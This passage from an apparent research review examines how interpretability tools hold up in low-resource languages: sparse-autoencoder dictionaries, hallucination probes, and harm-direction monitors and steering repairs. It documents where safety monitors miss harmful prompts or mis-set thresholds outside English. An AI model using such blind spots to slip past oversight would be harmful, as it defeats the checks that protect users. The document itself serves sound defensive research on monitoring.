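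*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports reconstruction errors by language for dictionaries trained on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On puzzles about the relative positions of objects, the mean squared error was 0.136 in English, 0.252 in Arabic and 0.798 in Chinese. These differences may not show that dictionaries describe low-resource languages less faithfully.

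However, the training details imply that An and colleagues trained separate dictionaries for each language, on 2,000 puzzles apiece. Each had about 115,000 latents and 300,000 to 420,000 tokens of training text, or roughly three tokens per latent. Comparing their errors therefore compares small training runs, not how well one dictionary handles three languages. The errors also don't rise with rarity, because Chinese is much more common on the web than Arabic but had three times the error. Even the Chinese dictionaries reproduced more than 99.6% of the variance.

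### Changing only the dictionary's data

The paired dictionaries in *Multilingual Steering by Design* come closest to isolating the effect of training data, because the two sets differ only in that data. The multilingual set was trained on Tibetan and Maltese as well as widely used languages. According to the training settings, each dictionary processed only about 123 million tokens of its much larger corpus, or about 6 million per language for the multilingual set.

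The researchers tested the dictionaries by using them to steer the model into writing in a chosen language. For each language, they took the average latent activations on text in that language and subtracted the average on text in the other languages. They then added this difference to the latents while the model was translating or summarising. On Gemma 2 9B, the multilingual dictionaries gave better control over the language and better text than the English-only ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, text quality improved less, and control over the language did not clearly improve.

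The researchers argue that English-only dictionaries represent rare, language-specific features weakly or not at all. The steering results fit that explanation, but they measure what the model writes after an edit, not what the dictionary fails to reproduce. The main results are also averages over 20 languages, most of them well supported, so they don't show whether Tibetan and Maltese gained more than French.

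A second analysis in the same paper bears more directly on lost information. The researchers calculated how strongly the languages' difference vectors correlate with one another, then defined separability as

s = 1 − λ₁ / (λ₁ + … + λ_N),

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, λ₁ is the largest, and N is the number of languages. If all the vectors point the same way, s is 0. If they are uncorrelated, s is 1 − 1/N, or about 0.95 for 21 languages.

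At every layer, languages were less separable in Llama Scope, an open collection of feature dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, than in the model's raw activations. The researchers attribute this to training data skewed towards English and to the design of the autoencoders, but they can't tell how much each contributes. This result is the best available evidence that a dictionary loses information the model has. However, the lost information is about which language a text is in, and a monitor for dangerous requests needs information about the text's content.

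### Can one latent serve many languages?

If languages share latents, a concept that is rare in Swahili text can still have a latent. In the best-known example of sharing, Templeton and colleagues found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge that fired on text about the bridge in every language they showed, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. However, none of these was a low-resource language, and a famous landmark is an easy case.

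*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* offers a more systematic count. Besides the 540 language-specific latents, the researchers found 503 that at least two languages shared. Latents common to nine or more of the 15 languages were mostly in the early and middle layers, while language-specific ones were mostly in the middle and late layers. This suggests that the choice of layer affects how well a latent works across languages. But the test selects latents that fire on over a tenth of all tokens in some language, and a latent for explosives would never fire that often. The count is therefore weak evidence about the concepts that monitors are meant to detect.

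The model uses the directions of language-specific latents, so these latents are not just a by-product of the dictionary. Deng and colleagues ranked latents by how much more strongly they activated in one language than in the others, then removed the directions of the top two from the model's activations. The model became much worse at predicting text in that language, while its predictions in other languages changed far less. This test shows that the model relies on a direction, but unlike the loss after substitution, it doesn't measure how much of the activation the dictionary misses.

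These latents also respond to context. When a French or Korean noun came at the end of a Spanish sentence, the latent for Spanish became more active on that noun and the latent for the noun's own language became less active. A developer who tests latents only on monolingual text may therefore get misleading results for people who mix languages.

Shared latents would not help a monitor much if they were too weak in low-resource languages. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, tested whether strengthening such latents improves a model's reasoning. They looked for latents that were prominent when a model solved a problem in English but not when it failed the same problem in another language. They then strengthened those latents while the model reasoned in the other language.

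Boosting selected latents in Gemma 2 9B raised accuracy on Swahili grade-school maths problems from 75.6% to 79.2%, closing about a quarter of the gap with English. On harder problems, accuracy in Korean rose from 49.2% to 52.4%. These gains suggest that some latents found in English are also useful in Swahili and Korean, even if the model does not activate them enough on its own. But the effects are small. The Swahili gain is nine problems out of 250, and on the harder problems in Vietnamese, boosting random latents worked slightly better than boosting the selected ones.

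A latent that fires in several languages may also mean different things in each. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* describes a latent that met the test for Japanese but responded strongly to certain Bulgarian word parts. Another met the test for Turkish but also picked out verb endings in Romance languages. Developers usually name a latent after the examples that activate it most strongly, so a name based on English text may be wrong in another language. This could cause false alarms even though the latent fires reliably.

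### What reconstruction error can hide

If a dictionary leaves evidence of harm in its reconstruction error, no analysis of its latents can find that evidence, and the size of this error varies widely between dictionaries. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) measured fidelity at the last token of the prompt as 1 − ‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖, where x is the activation and x̂ is its reconstruction. The squared error as a share of the activation's squared length is therefore (1 − fidelity)². The ranges below cover the layers they tested and are not broken down by language.

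| Dictionaries | Model | Fidelity | Error as a share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 4B | 0.90 to 0.96 | 0.2 to 1% |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.45 to 0.73 | 7 to 30% |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 to 0.55 | 20 to 55% |

Gemma Scope 2 could describe one language badly despite its low average errors. If Khmer made up 0.1% of the test text and the dictionary missed half of every Khmer activation, the average error would rise by only about 0.05 percentage points. A monitor can also depend on a small signal. If the harmfulness signal accounted for 0.5% of an activation's squared length, a dictionary with a 1% error could miss it completely.

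Qian and Scherrer found a case where a high-fidelity dictionary described a signal poorly. They gave Gemma 3 4B translation prompts and copied its activation at the last token from a run that produced good English into a run that should have produced another language. At the layer where the switch to English took effect, the model wrote in English in 76 to 97% of cases. When they instead edited three to seven latents per layer that they had matched to the languages, the model wrote in English in only 0 to 5% of cases, the same as with no edit.

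The latents also fit the direction behind the switch poorly. At layer 15, the 50 most relevant latents accounted for 48% of its variance on average, and the top 100 for only 54%. The remaining variance may be spread over many more latents or missing from the dictionary. Qian and Scherrer caution that another dictionary might capture the signal better. With Llama Scope, fidelity was so low that they could not run the test.

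## Do hallucination probes lose accuracy in low-resource languages?

Hallucination probes usually lose some accuracy in low-resource languages. How much they lose depends on the task, the model and whether the probe's training examples included the language. A hallucination probe uses a model's activations to predict whether the model's answer is a hallucination, meaning that the answer is false or that the source material doesn't support it.

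### An early comparison of 16 languages

In *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to tell true statements, such as "The city of Lyon is in France", from false ones. They machine-translated 1,496 English statements into 15 other languages and trained a separate probe for each language. On the larger of two Gemma models, the probes were 99% accurate in English, French and Spanish, but 81% accurate in Burmese, 72% in Telugu and 54% in Oriya, compared with about 50% for guessing.

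On the largest Qwen model, probe accuracy was 99% in English but 39% in Tamil. With about 300 test statements, 39% is too far below 50% to be due to chance. The Tamil probe had evidently not learned to detect truth. It may have memorised cities instead. If the same city appears in both a true statement and a false one, a probe that memorised the city from the first statement would get the second one wrong.

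The probes did worse in these results, but the model may have been the cause. A model that can't identify a city from its Tamil name cannot represent whether a statement using that name is true. Detecting hallucinations may be easier than judging truth, because the probe only has to detect that the model lacks the answer.

### Probes trained in each language

The most detailed study is *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, in which Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) compared English with German, Hindi, and two languages they regard as low-resource, Bengali and Urdu. They tested four open models, from Mistral 7B to Llama 70B, on five tasks. Three tasks tested factual recall by asking for a place's capital, country or official language. The other two were four-option multiple-choice exams, one in STEM and one in the humanities, and neither included Urdu. Each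 task had about 2,500 questions per language.

For each task and language, the researchers trained a probe on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Each probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer. Its input was the model's final-layer activation at the point where the model began its answer.

On factual recall, the models' accuracy was 62 to 64% lower in Bengali than in English, but the probes' AUROC was only 1 to 6% lower. On the exams, accuracy was 31 to 36% lower and AUROC 18 to 22% lower. These AUROC figures come from a single split of the questions. The researchers also repeated the training on 20 random splits, which gives more reliable averages across the four models.

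| Task | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Bengali | AUROC, English | AUROC, Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77% | 28% | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Countries | 78% | 28% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Official languages | 81% | 31% | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| STEM exam | 61% | 42% | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Humanities exam | 66% | 42% | 0.77 | 0.64 |

The recall results probably understate how well the models did in Bengali. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, and checked samples of 50 answers by hand. For Llama 70B in Bengali, this rule matched the human judgement on 82% of the capitals and 78% of the official languages. Outside English, most of the rule's errors were correct answers marked wrong because they were spelled differently, so the probes also learned from some wrong labels.

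Some of the averaged results are based on very few correct answers. For example, Mistral 7B named the right country in Bengali only 5% of the time, or about 25 times in a test set of 500.

### Correcting for chance

To compare the two kinds of loss, Datta and colleagues define the Task Performance to Hallucination Ratio, or TPHR. For a language L it is

TPHR(L) = log₁₀( |accuracy(English) − accuracy(L)| / |AUROC(English) − AUROC(L)| ),

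with both measures in percentage points. A value of 0 means that accuracy and AUROC changed by the same number of points, and a value of 1 means that accuracy changed by ten times as many. For Bengali, the average results give a TPHR of 0.99 on capitals and 0.15 on the humanities exam.

The ratio doesn't account for the direction of a change, so an improvement in AUROC counts as instability. It also becomes erratic when AUROC barely changes. For Llama 8B on the countries task, accuracy was 46 points lower in Bengali and AUROC was 1 point higher, so the ratio inside the logarithm is 46. Over 20 splits, the AUROC difference was 0.2 points, which would raise the ratio to 230 even though the probe is no better.

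The third weakness matters most. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 but an accuracy near zero on open questions, so the probe's score has less room to fall than the model's. Suppose the model's accuracy on open questions falls from 80% to 40% and the probe's AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.65. Both have lost half their margin over chance, yet TPHR is 0.43, which suggests that the probe declined much less than the model.

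A fairer comparison uses the fraction of its margin over chance that each measure loses. Chance accuracy is 25% on the exams and is assumed to be zero on the recall tasks, though a model that always guessed "English" would get some official languages right.

| Task | Share of accuracy margin lost in Bengali | Share of AUROC margin lost in Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 63% | 16% |
| Countries | 64% | 1% |
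| Official languages | 62% | 8% |
| STEM exam | 53% | 45% |
| Humanities exam | 60% | 49% |

After this correction, the probes still lose little accuracy on factual recall, but on the exams they lose almost as much as the models do. The single split makes the humanities result look slightly worse, with AUROC falling from 0.79 to about 0.62, a loss of 57% of its margin over chance.

### Lucky guesses

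The exam results may reflect the multiple-choice format more than the quality of the probes. When a model guesses among four options, a quarter of its guesses are correct by chance. No probe can separate these from the wrong guesses, because the model has no information about which ones are correct.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a language model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at random. Its accuracy is then

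a = k + (1 − k) / 4.

Now imagine a perfect probe that gives every known answer a higher score than every guess. A random correct answer is a known one with probability k / a, in which case it outscores any wrong answer. Otherwise it is a lucky guess and outscores a wrong answer half the time. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

k / a + ½(1 − k / a) = ½ + k / (2a).

On the humanities exam, this ceiling averages 0.91 across the four models in English and 0.72 in Bengali, so even a perfect probe would lose 45% of its margin over chance. The real probes lost 49%. On the STEM exam, a perfect probe would lose 41% and the real probes lost 45%. Lucky guesses could therefore account for most of the decline.

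This is only a rough estimate, because real models also have partial knowledge and misconceptions. The English probes were well below their ceiling, but the estimate does fit the weakest case, in which Mistral 7B scored 26% on the humanities exam in Bengali, barely above guessing, and its probe had an AUROC of 0.55. Such a probe is little help to a user who wants to know whether a Bengali exam answer is right, but better probes or more Bengali training data would not help much if the model is mostly guessing.

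### Is a yes-or-no judgement easier?

Datta and colleagues suggest that the probes are stable because their task is simpler than the model's. To answer a question, the model must choose each token from a large vocabulary, and text in low-resource languages often splits into more tokens, and rarer ones. The probe only has to choose between "correct" and "hallucinated", whatever the language.

Their evidence is the entropy of each choice, which is low when almost all the probability goes to one option and high when the probability is spread out. On the capitals task, the entropy of the first answer token for three of the models averaged 0.36 in English and 1.47 in Bengali. For the probes, the average was 0.31 in English and 0.48 in Bengali.

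On this task the probes' entropy rose by more than half, although the paper calls it stable. It had little room to rise further, because the entropy of a choice between two options can't exceed 0.69 if the researchers used natural logarithms. Entropy also measures how confident a probe is, not how accurate. The lowest value in the study, 0.07, came from the Mistral 7B probe on the countries task in Hindi. The model was right only 7% of the time there, so a probe could be very confident by labeling almost every answer as wrong.

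The exam probes also made yes-or-no judgements and lost nearly half their margin, so the simplicity of the judgement can't be the whole explanation. Another possibility is that activations show whether the model recalled a fact, even in languages where recall often fails. The mix of questions could also help the probes. If a model can name only famous capitals in Bengali, its correct answers may be unusually easy to separate from the rest. Researchers could test this by training and scoring the probes on question sets with the same share of correct answers in every language.

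### Comparing sampled answers

Datta and colleagues also tested two black-box detectors, which use the model's output but not its activations. Both sample 20 more answers to the same question. SelfCheckGPT measures how closely the original answer's wording matches that of the samples. Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups.

The probes had a higher average AUROC than two black-box detectors, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, on all five tasks in both English and Bengali. On the Bengali capitals task, for example, the probes scored 0.74 on the single split, compared with 0.66 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.61 for semantic entropy. On the Bengali humanities exam, the black-box detectors scored only 0.53 and 0.56.

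The comparison favours the probes, which were trained on about 2,000 labelled answers per task and language, while the black-box detectors used none. SelfCheckGPT also seems sensitive to the number of samples. For Mistral 7B on English capitals, its AUROC was 0.71 with 20 samples but averaged 0.58 over runs with 10, 15 and 20. Still, the result suggests that a developer who has labelled answers in a language should use them to train a probe, which also avoids generating 20 extra answers.

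### A test in Amharic

Bengali has far more speakers and more online text than many languages, so a rarer language is a harder test. In *MULTIHALUDET*, Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) tested a more elaborate detector on French, Bengali and Amharic, which they class as high-, medium- and low-resource. The detector computes statistics, such as size and spread, for the activations at up to 32 layers. A small neural network and an ensemble of standard classifiers then turn these statistics into a score.

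The test used two question-and-answer datasets, HaluEval and TriviaQA, which the researchers translated with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the AUROC for Mistral 7B. "Best baseline" is the highest score among the existing methods they compared.

| Language | HaluEval | HaluEval, best baseline | TriviaQA | TriviaQA, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
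| French | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Bengali | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Amharic | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

Results for Llama 2 7B were similar. Across both models and both data sets, the new detector lost 19 to 25% of its margin over chance in Bengali and 41 to 51% in Amharic, where the best baselines lost 73 to 92%. Comparing detectors only in English would therefore understate how much the choice of detector matters in a rare language.

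However, this test used prepared answers rather than the models' own. In the TriviaQA set, the correct answers came from the original data and the wrong ones from Gemma 2 2B, a small model. A detector could do well by recognising Gemma's style, and translation might weaken that style. Activations may therefore distinguish these prepared answers better or worse than they reveal a model's own errors. Alvi and colleagues also do not make clear whether they retrained the detector for each language, so part of the loss in Amharic could come from using a detector trained on another language.

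### Probes trained only on English

Many developers will lack labelled answers in languages other than English. Datta and colleagues simulated this by training probes on English answers and testing them on the other languages. They also trained probes on all five languages together. The table shows AUROC on capitals, averaged over the four models, using the single split.

| Tested on | Trained on the same language | Trained on English only | Trained on all five |
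|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Hindi | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Bengali | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Urdu | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The English-trained probes' AUROC was 0.79 in English and 16 to 33% lower in the other languages. For probes that read a different part of the model, the output of the last attention block, the drop was roughly 20 to 35%. In Bengali, the English-trained probes performed close to chance. Probes trained on all five languages did almost as well as probes trained on each language separately, so one probe can work for all five if its training examples cover them. These probes were trained on about 2,000 labelled answers in each language, and the experiment doesn't show how few would be enough.

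The activations clearly contained a signal in Bengali, since probes trained on Bengali found it. Datta and colleagues conclude that each language needs its own classifier, and they illustrate the problem with invented scores. In English, hallucinations centre on −5 and correct answers on 5. In Urdu, hallucinations centre on 10 and correct answers on −10. Because the order of the two groups is reversed, the English probe would have an AUROC near 0 in Urdu, and moving the threshold would not help. The actual AUROCs were near 0.5, which suggests instead that the pattern learned in English has little to do with correctness in Bengali.

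On the exams, by contrast, probes trained in English did nearly as well as probes trained in the language being tested. On the Bengali humanities exam, the English-trained probes had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.63 for probes trained in Bengali. One possible reason is that the first token of an exam answer is A, B, C or D in every language, while a capital's name starts with a token in the local script. This could matter because the probes use activations from the final layer, which are closely tied to the token the model is about to produce.

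In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to recognise questions with a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?". The probes transferred best between eight languages in the middle or upper-middle layers, and less well in the final ones. At the best layer of Qwen2.5 7B, a probe trained on English was 89% accurate in English and 79% accurate in Khmer, the language where it did worst. Datta and colleagues may therefore have found such poor transfer partly because they probed the final layer.

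Xiao and colleagues also reduced the gap without retraining the probe. Their simplest method adds a fixed vector Δ to every activation in the new language, so that its average matches the average in the probe's own language. For a linear probe,

w · (x + Δ) + b = w · x + (b + w · Δ),

so this amounts to changing the threshold. Their other method fits a linear map from activations in the new language to activations on the same questions in the original language, which can also correct a difference in direction. The linear map closed most of the gap. It requires translated questions, but no labels in the new language.

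How well detectors transfer between languages also depends on the model. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained detectors on a model's answers to about 600 English questions and tested them on its answers to Arabic translations of other questions from the same set. The detectors used attention patterns, output token probabilities and changes in activations between layers.

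| Model | AUROC in Arabic, trained on Arabic | AUROC in Arabic, trained on English |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Aya | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Ministral | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| ALLaM | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| SILMA | 0.79 | 0.43 |

Probes transferred worst in ALLaM and SILMA, two models built specifically for Arabic. The researchers attribute this to training data weighted towards Arabic, which may have left the two languages less well aligned inside the models. They normalised each feature separately in each language, so a uniform shift in the features can't explain SILMA's score. The test set had only about 190 questions, but the difference between Phi-4-mini and SILMA is far larger than the variation between repeated runs.

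The most favourable evidence on transfer comes from *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, where Singh (2026) tested probes on Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Singh made the Hinglish text by replacing some of the content words in Hindi questions and passages with English ones. Across three models, English-trained probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.94 on this text, and Hindi-trained probes had 0.94 to 0.99. These scores come from the best of several layers for each training language, usually one near the middle of the model.

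These scores are hard to interpret because the English-trained probes did better on Hinglish than probes usually did on English. Very few of the Hindi and Hinglish answers counted as correct. For Mistral 7B, only 17 of 2,242 answers did in Hindi, compared with 61% in English, even though each question came with a passage containing the answer. Singh instructed the model in English and counted an answer as correct if enough of its words matched a reference answer. If the model often replied in English to Hindi questions, even its correct replies would have been labeled hallucinations. Datta and colleagues saw models switch to English in this way and wrote prompts in each language to prevent it. Singh's probes may therefore have learned partly to detect which language the model was about to use.

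## Is the harm signal missing in low-resource languages, or only shifted?

In the small open models that researchers have tested, the harm signal is usually present in low-resource languages, but it is lower or weaker than in English. These models often answer harmful requests in low-resource languages that they would refuse in English, but if a model encodes the harm without acting on it, a monitor can still catch those requests.

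### How far refusal falls

The most detailed study of this question is by Aziz and colleagues, who tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in 23 languages. Their prompts come from PolyRefuse, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built for *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* by translating English prompts with Google Translate. Aziz and colleagues added nine languages in the same way, including five of the six low-resource ones. Each language has 572 harmful test prompts and 500 harmless ones taken from a collection of everyday instructions. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply was a refusal.

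| Languages | Qwen, harmful prompts refused | Gemma, harmful prompts refused | Llama, harmful prompts refused | Average, harmful prompts refused | Average, harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource (10) | 85.6% | 94.5% | 83.5% | 87.9% | 1.1% |
| Medium-resource (7) | 74.4% | 92.5% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 1.7% |
| Low-resource (6) | 28.8% | 70.3% | 32.5% | 43.9% | 9.9% |

Most of the fall comes between the medium- and low-resource languages. Refusals also become less closely related to harm. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of the harmful prompts and 5.4% of the harmless ones. Among the low-resource languages, it refused harmful prompts most often in Yoruba, at 43.5%, but it also refused 39.8% of the harmless Yoruba prompts. Aziz and colleagues therefore report selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, which is only 3.7 percentage points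 for Qwen in Yoruba.

The gap between tiers doesn't seem to depend on the choice of judge. In the four low-resource languages where the researchers also used Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, the average refusal rate for harmful prompts changed by less than 4 points for every model. Figures for single languages are less reliable. Llama's refusal rate for harmful prompts in Japanese was 57% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but 95% with PolyGuard, another classifier.

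But not every non-refusal is harmful. Aziz and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to count garbled or irrelevant text as a non-refusal, and some models write poorly in rare languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) separates harmful replies, failed replies (such as unusable text) and refusals for four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Harmful replies fell from 64% in English to 53% in four lower-resource languages, while failed replies rose from 8% to 22% and refusals stayed near 25%. Some of the non-refusals that Aziz and colleagues counted may also have been useless to the person asking.

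### Measuring harmfulness along one direction

Refusal rates can't show whether a model encodes harmfulness, so Aziz and colleagues also examined activations. They computed a harmfulness direction from high-resource languages alone:

v = mean of h(x) over harmful prompts − mean of h(x) over harmless prompts

v̂ = v / ‖v‖

s(x) = v̂ · h(x).

Here h(x) is the model's activation for prompt x at one layer, and s(x) is the prompt's harmfulness score. Applying v̂ to Khmer or Yoruba tests cross-lingual transfer, because no prompts in those languages were used to define v̂.

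The AUROC was above 0.85 in most of the languages tested, far enough above chance to show that the signal is not completely absent in them. GPT-4o-mini's mistakes can't affect this result, because the labels come from the dataset and not from the model's replies.

A monitor with an AUROC of 0.85 can still miss most harmful prompts when its false-alarm rate is kept low. If the scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow normal distributions with equal spread, it would detect 43% of harmful prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate and only 19% at 1%.

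In all three models, Aziz and colleagues also found that harmful prompts in lower-resource languages tend to score lower than those in high-resource languages. Since refusal is associated with high scores, fewer of these prompts reach the range where the model usually refuses. A monitor with a threshold set on English data would miss more of them for the same reason.

### Two reasons for a lower score

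Harmful prompts can score lower in a low-resource language because all scores have shifted or because harmful and harmless scores are closer together. In an invented example, harmless scores in a high-resource language follow N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores follow N(3, 1). A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of harmless prompts (false alarms) and 91% of harmful prompts (recall). The other rows show what might happen in a low-resource language if both standard deviations stay at 1.

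| Case | Harmless mean | Harmful mean | AUROC | Recall at the old threshold | Recall after resetting the threshold to 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource language | 0 | 3 | 0.98 | 91% | 91% |
| Both groups fall by 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.98 | 64% | 91% |
| Only harmful scores fall, by 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.92 | 64% | 64% |
| Only harmful scores fall, by 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 26% | 26% |

When both groups' scores fall by 1, a threshold of 0.645 restores the original performance, but no threshold can restore it when only the harmful scores fall. With a harmful mean of 1, the developer could catch 91% of harmful prompts by lowering the threshold to −0.36, but 64% of harmless prompts would also trigger alarms.

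The two middle rows have the same distribution of scores on harmful examples and the same recall at the old threshold, so a developer also needs harmless examples in the new language to tell them apart and choose a repair.

Real models probably have both problems. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, measured the harmfulness direction separately for English and five Indian languages in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major languages of India. They paired each harmful prompt with a closely matched harmless one. In the middle of the model, the English direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the directions for the other languages, so the directions were nearly the same. But the difference between the harmful and harmless averages had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the other languages.

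For a monitor that uses the English direction, the gap between the average harmful and harmless scores in an Indian language would be about 0.9 times that length, or 53 to 60% of the English gap. In the invented example, the harmful mean would be about 1.6 to 1.8 instead of 3, with the harmless mean still at 0. The loss would be smaller if the scores were also less spread out in those languages. But probes for harm were about 7 points more accurate in English, which suggests that the separation is weaker in the Indian languages. Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam are central to Sarvam's purpose, so the loss could be larger in languages that a model's developers hardly considered.

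### Adding and removing the direction

A direction might separate harmful from harmless prompts without affecting what the model does. To test this, Aziz and colleagues changed the activations while the model was running. They added the direction with

h′ = h + λv̂

and removed it with

h′ = h − (v̂ · h)v̂,

which sets the harmfulness score to zero and leaves the rest of the activation alone.

Adding the direction made all three models refuse more harmful prompts, although the best strength varied by model and resource tier. The effect was large on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Adding the direction to every prompt raised refusal from 6% to 72% for Qwen, 15% to 93% for Gemma and 16% to 62% for Llama. The test included no harmless prompts, so it does not show how many of those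 the models would have refused.

The size of the push makes these results harder to interpret. The researchers set λ to the upper quartile of harmful scores in high-resource languages minus the lower quartile of harmless ones. In the invented example, λ would be about 4.3, which is more than the distance of 3 between the two means. The experiments show that the direction can cause refusal, but because the push was so strong, they don't prove that a much smaller downward shift caused the missing refusals.

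Kompella and Mahajan took harmful prompts in Indian languages that Sarvam had answered and added the harm direction at every step of the model's output. Sarvam then refused 65% of these prompts, but only 4% of harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size produced refusals in about 13% of cases, so most of the effect comes from the harm direction itself and not just from disturbing the model.

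They also found that detecting harm and refusing are separate steps in Sarvam. The change in activations that accompanies a refusal grows towards the final layers and is nearly perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 in absolute value. Sarvam is a mixture-of-experts model, so every layer after the first sends each token to a few of its 128 specialised subnetworks, called experts. The researchers identified the ten experts per layer whose use correlated most strongly with harm and compared these sets between English and the other languages. The overlap (shared experts divided by all experts in either set) fell from 0.43 in the middle of the model to 0.03 in the last layer, which is no more than chance. This could explain how a model can detect harm in the same way across languages but refuse more reliably in some than in others.

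These results favour monitoring the middle layers. A probe for identifying a prompt's language was 99.6% accurate early in Sarvam, 40% in the middle and 96% at the end. The middle layers therefore depend least on language, and harm also became readable there. This fits Xiao and colleagues' results for false premises.

### A repair with 32 examples per class

Aziz and colleagues then used their findings to repair refusal without retraining the model. Their method classifies a prompt as harmful or harmless from its activation, then adds the harmfulness direction if the label is harmful and removes it otherwise.

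The classifier is a "rank-10" logistic probe, meaning it reads only ten directions in the activation. The researchers trained it on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in each high-resource language. In one version, they also set its threshold on high-resource data. In the other, they set a separate threshold for each low-resource language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in that language, without retraining the classifier.

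The table gives average selectivity in the six low-resource languages. CAST is an earlier method that also adds a direction when a prompt's score passes a threshold. The version shown used the same data as the full repair and was the best of the existing methods compared.

| Method | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
| CAST, with 32 target-language examples per class | 15.4 | 63.0 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
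| Rank-10 classifier, high-resource data only | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
| Rank-10 classifier, with 32 target-language examples per class | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

CAST did no better on average than leaving the models alone, so the more meaningful comparison is between the full repair and the unmodified models. The full repair raised refusals of harmful prompts from 43.9% to 67.2% and refusals of harmless prompts from 9.9% to 12.7%, which widened the gap between the two rates from 34.0 to 54.5 points. The increase in harmless refusals was uneven. For Qwen in Sinhala, they rose from 12% to 26%.

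Llama did worse when the method relied on high-resource data alone. In Khmer, for example, it refused 45% of harmful prompts without any intervention but only 25% with it. This is probably because many harmful Khmer prompts scored below the high-resource threshold, so the method treated them as harmless and removed the direction, preventing refusals the model would otherwise have made. With a threshold based on Khmer examples, Llama refused 58% of harmful prompts and about 5% of harmless ones, and the latter rate was the same as without any intervention.

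This is the clearest evidence for a shift in scores, because changing only the threshold turned a harmful intervention into a useful one. It also shows the danger of using an English threshold in another language when the monitor controls what the model does. A monitor that only raises alarms would merely have missed the Khmer prompts, but this one also weakened the model's own defences.

Thresholds sometimes carried over between low-resource languages. The researchers set the classifier's threshold in one language and tested it in another, measuring F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. For Gemma, F1 in Swahili was 0.97 to 0.98 with thresholds from the other languages, with few exceptions. For Llama, F1 averaged 0.80 with a threshold from the same language and 0.63 with one from another. Neither language family nor script explained which language pairs worked.

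Using ten directions instead of one raised F1 only from 0.78 to 0.81, averaged over models and amounts of calibration data, so most of the usable signal lies along one direction, at least for these prompts. Even with ten directions, Llama's F1 was only 0.72, compared with 0.82 for Qwen and 0.90 for Gemma. A new threshold helped Llama a great deal, but it probably separated harmful from harmless prompts less well to begin with.

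### Which harmful prompts still got through

After the repair, the models still failed to refuse about a third of the harmful prompts. Aziz and colleagues sorted these failures by whether the classifier had labelled the prompt harmful.

| Model | Harmful prompts still not refused | Share that the classifier labelled harmless | Share that the classifier labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 37% | 32.2% | 67.8% |
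| Gemma | 9% | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama | 52% | 49.7% | 50.3% |

Better detection would help Gemma most, since it nearly always refused once the method had added the direction. Most of Qwen's failures happened after the classifier had flagged the prompt and the method had added the direction. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 84% of harmful prompts, but Qwen still did not refuse most of the flagged prompts (52% of all harmful prompts). Some of these replies may have been garbled Amharic, which GPT-4o-mini would have counted as non-refusals.

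The cause of failure also varies by language within a model. In Burmese, 89% of Qwen's remaining failures were classifier errors, compared with 23% in Amharic. A developer who diagnosed the problem in one low-resource language could easily choose the wrong fix for another.

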